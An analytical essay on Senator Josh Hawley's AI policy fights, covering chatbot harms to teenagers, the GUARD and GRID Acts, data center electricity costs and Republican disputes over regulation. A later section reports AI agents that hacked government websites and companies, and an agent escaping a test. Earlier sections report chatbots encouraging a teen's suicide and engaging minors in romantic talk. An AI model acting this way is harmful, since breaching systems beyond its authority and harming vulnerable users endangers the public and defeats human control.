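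Hawley does not always make clear that these are allegations. His op-ed includes the words "as his parents allege", but in the First Things essay he tells Adam's story as fact. He also claims in the essay that AI is reaching troubled adolescents with "no liability", which the lawsuits contradict. In October 2025, facing several such lawsuits and a federal inquiry, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. This supports Hawley's belief that legal pressure changes products, but the pressure came largely from existing laws.

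He has a better argument about whether families can sue. At a November 2026 hearing on the gaming platform Roblox, he said that companies use arbitration clauses to "slam the courthouse door shut" on child victims of sexual exploitation. He and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin had just introduced a bill to bar companies from enforcing arbitration clauses agreed before a dispute when a minor is harmed online (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Another of their bills, which senators have attached to the annual defense bill, would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. Roblox replied that its legal position on arbitration "is not a measure of a company's safety record", which may be true, but private arbitration makes that record harder for outsiders to examine.

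### Meta's chatbot guidelines

The strongest evidence against a company came from Meta's own rules. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, but said the examples in it were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked.

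Hawley opened an investigation the next day. He writes that Meta approved the rules "to maintain engagement", but that motive is his inference. He also calls them a policy that "authorizes the sexual exploitation of an American child", although the rules prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. But Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, so they are hard to dismiss as one employee's mistake.

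### How common the harm is

Researchers know much more about how many teenagers use chatbots than about how many come to harm. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Over half used one regularly.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate covers all ages and does not show how many of these people ChatGPT helped or harmed. In a survey that RAND researchers published the following month, about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those said it had helped. Their answers are weak evidence that the advice was safe, particularly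 if a chatbot tends to agree with its users.

Hawley writes that the Raine and Setzer deaths "are not isolated stories", and the number of lawsuits supports this claim. But neither lawsuits nor the testimony of grieving parents can show how often such harm occurs. He concedes that AI did not cause the rise in sadness and suicidal thoughts among adolescents.

### What the GUARD Act would do

Hawley's main answer is the GUARD Act, which he introduced with Blumenthal and others in October 2025. His office summarizes the current bill in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). It would:

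- ban companies from providing minors with AI companions that simulate personal relationships or emotional interactions
- make companies criminally liable if their chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence
- require chatbots to tell all users that they are neither human nor licensed professionals

The original text set fines of up to $100,000 per offense for companies that knew of the risk or recklessly disregarded it. That is a small sum for OpenAI or Meta, though a criminal conviction would also damage a company's reputation and weaken its position in later lawsuits.

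It is uncertain how much the bill would have helped the two boys. The ban would clearly cover the kind of character Sewell Setzer used. Adam Raine had started using ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, for homework, and the ban would have protected him only if ChatGPT counted as a companion. The criminal penalties fit his case better. The disclosures would probably have done little, because a teenager can know that a chatbot is software and still become attached to it.

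The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 on April 30, 2026, sending it to the Senate floor. In June, Hawley blamed tech companies for pressure against a floor vote. The bill also competes with four child-safety proposals, some covering chatbots, that a Senate committee advanced in August. Those proposals set up a clash with a package the House had already passed (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). If the GUARD Act does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

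### Privacy, free speech and the alternatives to a ban

Privacy advocates worry most about the age verification required by the GUARD Act (Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue). A company cannot exclude minors without finding out which users are minors, so adults would have to prove their age too. Under the original bill, typing in a birth date was not enough. Many people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and they may stop if they have to show identification first. The sponsors tried to protect privacy in the same bill by limiting the age data that companies could collect, requiring encryption and banning the sale of the data. These limits would make a leak less damaging, but users still could not stay anonymous.

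The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle to the companion ban than to the rest of the bill. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks for pornography. The rules on sexual content therefore look safer than a ban on simulated friendship. In Garcia's case, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that stage, and the case settled before an appeals court could review that decision. Hawley weakens his position by telling Axios that Congress should "put a stop to" chatbots challenging religious beliefs. The GUARD Act would not do this, and courts would almost certainly strike down a law that did.

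Other critics want to leave more to parents. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that age verification and blanket bans failed for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. She recommends parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Her think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gets some of its funding from technology companies. A bill from the Utah Republican John Curtis and the California Democrat Adam Schiff also emphasizes parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

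Senator John Cornyn of Texas, a co-sponsor of the GUARD Act, told the committee that unregulated companions had already "harmed children all across the country" (Senator Cornyn's office, *Cornyn Backs AI Guardrails to Prevent Child Abuse*, 2026). That is a reason to act soon, but it does not show that a ban would work better than parental controls. The Raines' experience is a better argument for a ban, because they thought their son was using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and parents are unlikely to restrict a danger they don't know about. But a ban could also hurt some of the children it is meant to protect. When Character.AI announced its own limits, lawyers for the families suing it worried about suddenly cutting off teenagers who depended on the chatbots.

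### Festus and the cost of data centers

Hawley begins his complaint about household costs with Festus, Missouri, a river town south of St. Louis. Early in 2026 hundreds of residents packed a high school gymnasium to question a planned $6 billion data center. Nearly 40 of them spoke, asking who would pay for the power and what would happen to their water. The city council pointed to the developer's promises and approved the project. Voters then removed every incumbent council member who was up for reelection.

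Hawley's two accounts of this differ. In *First Things* the town has 12,000 people and votes "one week later", while in the op-ed it has about 14,000 and votes "a few weeks later". The 2020 census counted about 12,700. The differences don't affect his point that citizens should decide what gets built in their town. But the election shows only that the project was unpopular, not whether residents' bills would rise, which is what they were asking.

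### Whether data centers raise household bills

KRPS's *Sen. Josh Hawley wants data centers to build their own power plants* (2026) explains how data centers could raise other customers' electricity bills. Data centers use so much electricity that utilities have to build expensive new plants, and utilities typically spread the cost across all their customers. Hawley cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centers used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use as much as 12% by 2028.

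A large new customer can also lower everyone else's bills, because it helps pay for existing power lines and plants. Researchers at the same laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that states where demand had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. This complicates Hawley's argument, but the study mostly covers years when the grid had spare capacity.

The evidence from places where electricity supply is tight supports Hawley. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 mostly eastern states, holds auctions to secure enough power plants for future demand. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the 2025–26 auction to data centers, and customers pay that cost through their bills. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, legislative auditors found in 2024 that the centers were paying their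 share so far, but that further growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

Hawley told Axios that the threat to utility prices is "not speculative". He is right about the PJM region, but Missouri is not in it, and the effect elsewhere depends on spare capacity and on how regulators divide the costs. Mondaq's *State Regulation of Data Centers* reports that some opponents of new rules blame rising rates on carbon regulation instead. Technology companies negotiated a "ratepayer protection pledge" with President Trump, promising to cover their own costs. Hawley called the pledge "terrific" and said Congress should "write it into law", according to Missourinet's *Missouri's Josh Hawley says major tech companies should pay for energy* (2026).

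### The GRID Act

Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill on the subject in February 2026. The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026) covers private data centers that need at least 20 megawatts. Starting 180 days after it became law, new centers would have to get all their electricity, including backup power, from sources separate from the grid. Existing centers could stay connected for up to ten years if the Energy Department certified each year that they were not raising other customers' rates. They could qualify by paying credits to offset any increase. Violators would owe at least $1 million a day.

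Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, thinks the bill would achieve its purpose because utilities that are forbidden to connect a customer have no connection costs to pass on. Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) also quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who fears that uncertainty about power would cut off financing for projects in development and hurt American competitiveness. Craig Lawrence, an energy investor, doubts that the bill is constitutional, because states regulate utilities.

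The bill's main weakness is that it treats new data centers more harshly than old ones. An existing center can stay on the grid, at least for a decade, if it shows that it does no harm, but a new one cannot connect even if doing so would lower its neighbors' bills. Taking data centers off the grid would not fully protect households either. Many centers would burn natural gas, and the added demand could raise prices for everyone who heats a home with gas or buys electricity from a gas plant. Hawley also told Missourinet that data centers should have to pay for their own water supply, but the bill only requires them to disclose how much water they use.

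Oregon has taken a milder approach by making utilities charge data centers separate rates that reflect the costs they cause, and leaders in at least a dozen states have pursued something similar, according to News From The States. Data centers stay on the grid and can help pay for it, but the approach works only if regulators set the rates correctly.

### The data center moratorium

In November 2026 Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium on building data centers. Merino (2026) reported in *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* that he included it in a list of priorities for his party's last six weeks in the Senate majority. The GUARD Act was not on the list. His spokesperson said the moratorium should last until Congress passes "a bill of rights giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases". In September he had introduced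 the No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act, which would deny major technology companies special tax breaks for building in low-income communities.

Hawley had already written in *First Things* that companies should not build more data centers until they agreed to supply their own power, protect residential rates and safeguard local water. The November proposal instead leaves the decision to Congress, so a company willing to meet every condition would still have to wait for a law.

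Hawley's condition is much narrower than the one in the moratorium bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Their halt would last until Congress required government review of AI products before release and addressed job losses, the sharing of AI's wealth and electricity bills (S&P Global, 2026). Hawley's condition still needs clarifying, because rates also rise with storms, fuel prices and aging equipment, and no law can guarantee that they won't. He presumably means increases that data centers cause, which regulators would have to separate from the rest.

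In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the economist Matt Hasan said that Hawley had identified a real problem but that a nationwide halt was "a blunt and economically costly response". Hasan would instead make developers pay the extra costs they create. A national halt also fits poorly with what Hawley admires about Festus, because it would stop construction even in towns whose residents wanted a data center.

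## The Republican disagreement with Ted Cruz, David Sacks and the White House

To pass his data center moratorium, Hawley would have to win over a party whose leaders want faster construction. They also favor light-touch regulation, which adds few binding rules so that AI companies can innovate and stay ahead of China. Ted Cruz, who blocked Hawley's first AI bill in 2023, leads this side in the Senate. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, calculates that about 37% of the Senate's AI bills fall to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. David Sacks, a technology investor, made the same case inside the White House as Trump's AI adviser and has kept making it since he left.

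Hardly any Republicans oppose all AI regulation. None of those interviewed for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* said there should be no regulation at all. Republicans disagree about how strict the rules should be and who should write them.

### One national rulebook or fifty state laws

Cruz thinks the United States got internet policy right in the 1990s, when Bill Clinton let private companies lead and signed the law containing Section 230. In a 2024 op-ed with former senator Phil Gramm, he wrote that this approach "unleashed extraordinary economic growth and prosperity". He argues that Europe regulated heavily and produced far fewer global technology companies. A patchwork of fifty state AI laws would burden American companies in a similar way, and it would be harder on a startup than on Google, which can afford lawyers in every state.

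Kraus thinks this history is only partly right. The EU passed most of its major technology laws after American companies had become dominant, so those laws cannot fully explain the gap. But he agrees that European companies struggle to grow when each of 27 countries has its own rules, which is the part of the comparison relevant to state AI laws.

Hawley draws the opposite lesson from the same years because he regards Section 230 as the original mistake. He seems to think states should keep their power to pass AI laws at least until Congress does something useful. "We shouldn't be doing a moratorium," he told Everett (2025), in *AI regulation delays plague Congress*. "We should be doing something, though." But his GRID Act would overrule state utility regulators, and most of his AI bills are federal, so he does not consistently defend the states. He would probably accept a single set of national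 rules if they were strict.

Cruz's Sandbox Act, introduced in September 2025, would loosen federal regulation by letting a company ask an agency to waive a regulation that hinders its AI product. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would make the final decision. A waiver would last up to two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a maximum of ten years. The office would also send Congress a yearly list of regulations to repeal or amend, which Congress could do by simple majority. The bill would not affect state laws, acts of Congress or anyone's right to sue.

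Loosening two of the rules that businesses object to could harm other people. The Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they turned down an application, because some AI models are hard to explain. A rejected borrower would then have less chance of spotting a mistake. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, complains that transport rules often assume a human operator, but Hawley wants to write that assumption into law.

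### The race with China

Sacks argued in June 2026 that "an FDA for AI" could make the United States lose the AI race to China, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said. The Food and Drug Administration keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, which usually takes years, so a similar process for AI would take longer than the US lead would last.

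He also compared alarm about AI to alarm about climate change, and said there was "very little evidence" for it, though he would act if evidence appeared. But in the same interview he described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon", which seems to be evidence for alarm. His evidence on employment is thin. He credited AI with "a lot of" the 172,000 jobs the economy added in May, but a monthly total cannot show which jobs AI created or destroyed.

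Hawley objects that racing ahead on AI would hurt workers and families, though he does not dispute that the country is in a race. His 2023 proposals, reported by Axios, included banning imports of Chinese AI technology and forbidding American companies to help China develop its own. These measures would protect the American lead by slowing China down, which would leave Congress free to regulate at home. They would not help if Chinese developers can catch up without American assistance.

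### Whether companies can police themselves

Trump would leave most decisions to the companies. In September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about existential risks, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He predicted that AI and data centers would be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) also reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

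Vice President JD Vance distrusts the companies for a different reason. When AI executives asked for government oversight that month, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse", because large companies can use heavy regulation to shut out small ones. This should trouble Hawley, who predicted in 2023 that rich companies would resist AI rules. If the companies now want some rules, he has to show that they don't want the ones he proposes. Liability is probably his best example, since it costs the most for the companies that do the most damage.

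Hawley says citizens should make the decisions about AI, through Congress and the courts. In his June op-ed, he wrote that AI "cannot be left to" the companies and that Americans are not "raw material in the hands of Silicon Valley". In a letter to congressional leaders that September, he and Blumenthal wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

### The state-law moratorium

The two sides first fought openly in 2025, over a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. House Republicans put an outright ban into Trump's tax-and-spending bill. The Senate could pass that bill with a simple majority only if its provisions affected the budget, so Cruz made the ban a condition for receiving federal money. The Texas Tribune reported that states would have to give up regulating AI for ten years to draw on a $500 million AI infrastructure fund. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's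 senior Democrat, warned that a loophole also put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk.

Hawley vowed on Steve Bannon's podcast to remove the provision. An advocate for AI safeguards quoted in Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* recalled that Hawley was one of the first lawmakers who wanted to "burn this proposal to the ground". Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also opposed it. The governor of Texas, Cruz's own state, had just signed an AI law, and the Republican state senator Angela Paxton called Cruz's provision "federal overreach".

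Most of the 47 Democrats were ready to vote against the provision, so a handful of Republicans could defeat it. In late June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Blackburn that cut the term to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, which matters to Tennessee's musicians. But the exemptions covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Cruz voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

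The margin makes the party look more united than it was, because once the compromise had collapsed, senators who liked the idea had nothing to gain by voting for a provision that was about to fail. Trump asked for a similar measure that November, and *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (Nusca, 2025) describes the resistance. Republican leaders failed to get the measure into the annual defense bill.

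### The executive orders and the accord

Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025, he ordered federal agencies to curb state AI laws that "threaten to stymie innovation" and told Sacks and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, to draft a national framework for Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal grants. The pressure seems to have worked on some Republicans. According to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), fear of angering the White House was hindering AI safety bills in several Republican states by March.

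The White House published its four-page framework that month, but it did not settle how far federal law should override state law. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reports that Kratsios hoped to have a bill on the president's desk within the year. Hawley was friendlier than his reputation suggests and saw "a lot to work with", especially on children's safety, according to Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026). But he added that anyone who wants to be pro-worker has to "start doing stuff for workers".

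In early June 2026 Trump signed another order asking leading AI companies to let the government check new models for cyber and national security threats 30 days before release, though companies can refuse. By Sacks's figures, 30 days is between a ninth and a sixth of the American lead, and the administration evidently thought that delay was acceptable. Companies can also keep developing their next model during the check, so delaying a release by 30 days need not shorten the lead by 30 days.

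Hours after the signing, Hawley gave his covenant speech at the American Compass gala, down the street from the White House. He challenged Republicans to be the "party of the covenant", by which he meant putting workers and families ahead of the AI companies. He promised that "the technology will answer to our principles", according to his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*. The Dispatch described the speech as an implicit indictment of Vance and noted that Hawley was careful not to criticize Trump.

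On September 29, AI executives signed a White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". It made each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and laid out "layers of controls and audits". Hawley usually judges a rule by whether it gives people grounds to sue, which a moral obligation does not.

### The hearing on AI agents that hacked other systems

Hawley held a hearing the day after the executives signed. AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked government websites and other companies. Hawley was already investigating OpenAI over one of these cases, a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

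He treated the problem as one of defective products. If a company makes an agent recklessly and it crashes an emergency room or shuts down a bank, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his planned bill, which would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies, and to users who send an agent to commit a crime.

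Rick Scott of Florida answered that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the country had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears but said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind. Neither point settles who should pay for the hospital's emergency room. Liability costs companies more than the damages, because they also pay for insurance and for defending weak cases. But under Hawley's standard, a careful company should lose few lawsuits. If the total cost would be ruinous, then either courts would often decide cases wrongly or AI companies are often reckless.

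Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human defendants. A company whose agent escapes from a test probably did not intend a break-in. Ohm recommended strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. He also said that state tort law could already support lawsuits, so a broad federal override of state law might remove some of the accountability Hawley wants.

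Blumenthal used the hearing to promote the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley had introduced a year earlier. The bill would set up a program in the Energy Department to test the most advanced AI systems for risks such as loss of control or use as a weapon by a foreign adversary. Developers would have to take part before deploying a system, and violators would owe at least $1 million a day.

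"It's pretty modest, our bill is, honestly," Hawley said in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. He is right that it falls short of an FDA, because developers would have to submit to tests but would not need approval. It is less modest in requiring the department to draft options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalization, if such a system seemed likely to arise. The risks the bill covers also include "a significant erosion" of "healthy labor markets". Tests can't show how many people employers will replace with a model, though they can show whether it is able to hack a bank.

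### Where other Republicans stand

The Republicans closest to Hawley agree with him on different things. Blackburn helped defeat the state-law moratorium, but she titled her own AI bill partly as a way to end "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", so she objects to overriding state laws without putting protections in their place. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida objects to preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, and called the administration's attempt "bad policy" and "even worse politics". The Institute for Family Studies' *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape* (2026) reprints part of the Politico article that reported his remarks.

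The Republicans concerned about data centers are a slightly different group. Newsweek reports that Roger Marshall of Kansas would "certainly support" local moratoriums. Jon Husted of Ohio wrote a bill to make technology companies pay for the power their data centers need, and Trump said he would have signed it if Democrats had not blocked it. Ashley Moody of Florida took a middle position at Hawley's hearing, asking about fraud, harm to children and how incidents are reported.

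Trump's "hoax" remark divided the party in another way. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). One of them was Tillis, who said, "It's not a hoax." He had also been the only senator to vote to keep the moratorium on state AI laws, so a Republican can evidently take the risks seriously without wanting each state to regulate AI.

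Vance agrees with each side on some points. He distrusts large companies, as Hawley does, and says American workers should benefit from AI. But he also says that AI "will never replace human beings", which Hawley doubts. The Dispatch quotes him telling the New York Times in 2025 that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans could end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, calls him an accelerationist "who doesn't trust Silicon Valley". So far, his accelerationism has mattered more than that distrust on the bills Hawley cares about.

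Cruz and Hawley agree most about protecting children. Cruz sits on the Judiciary Committee, whose 22 members voted unanimously for the GUARD Act. He also led the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove nude images posted without the subject's consent, including images made with AI.

### What Republican voters think

Hawley's side often cites a survey from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has publicly warned against preemption. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with a national sample and larger samples in Michigan and five Republican states. They showed people five statements about AI in random order without naming the speakers. The results for American voters were:

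| Speaker | Main point of the statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | Help American companies win by removing red tape | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, an investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

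Hiding the names was a good choice, because many voters would otherwise have judged the speaker. But the figures cover voters of all parties, so they do not show that Republicans prefer Hawley to Sacks. Hawley's statement also fell short of a majority. The test compares rhetoric, and a voter could agree with both men, since Hawley describes a threat and Sacks recommends a policy.

The survey's experiment on candidates gives more evidence about Republicans. Toscano and Stone told each person a candidate's party and one position on AI, both chosen at random, and asked whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters favored Republicans who would hold AI companies liable for harm to children. Nationally, they were roughly neutral toward Republicans who supported preemption, but in the 17 states where Trump did best, they said they were less likely to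 vote for them. In Democratic states, Republican voters favored candidates who supported preemption, which contradicts Toscano and Stone's statement that no pro-AI position wins votes. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that what people tell a pollster about changing their vote is weak evidence of what they will do.

Other research suggests that conservatives care about AI policy without sharing AI developers' fears. Participants in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Warnings from Altman, Musk and Amodei were fairly persuasive to liberals but not to conservatives. Hawley usually talks about jobs, children and electric bills, which may work better with his own voters.

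### Whether Hawley is running for president

Some Republicans suspect that Hawley's campaign against AI is meant to set up a run for president. In January, Axios' *Hawley's moves toward 2028 bid annoy White House* (2026) reported that Trump and his allies were angry about moves that looked like preparation for one. In September, Hawley said he had "no intention" of running in 2028 (Nitzberg, 2026, *Josh Hawley shoots down prospect of 2028 White House bid*). By December 2 he was considering it, and he said the midterm results were the reason (Keegan, 2026, *Sen. Josh Hawley says he's considering a 2028 presidential run*).

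Hawley's record makes it hard to believe that he invented the cause for the 2028 presidential race. He was already making his argument about work in 2019 and his argument about technology companies in 2021. In June 2023 he proposed requiring a license to create generative AI models, which goes further than anything in the Risk Evaluation Act. He has also broken with the White House on abortion and war powers, which have nothing to do with AI companies.

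Even if Hawley has held these views for years, ambition may explain why he is pressing them harder now that they are popular. He called for the data center moratorium about a week after his party's losses, and it is blunter than the conditions he had set out in *First Things*.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Stokel-Walker cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on Election Day in which 42% of registered voters said limiting data center construction was very important or the most important issue to them.

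Hawley wants Senate Republicans to act before then, but they have shown little sign that they can. Bipartisan talks on AI safety had already stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In January Cruz will lose the chairmanship that gave him power over many AI bills, and Hawley will lose the subcommittees he used for his hearings. Hawley may lose less than Cruz, because Blumenthal and Hawley's other Democratic partners will be in the majority. But any bill they pass will still need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override a veto.
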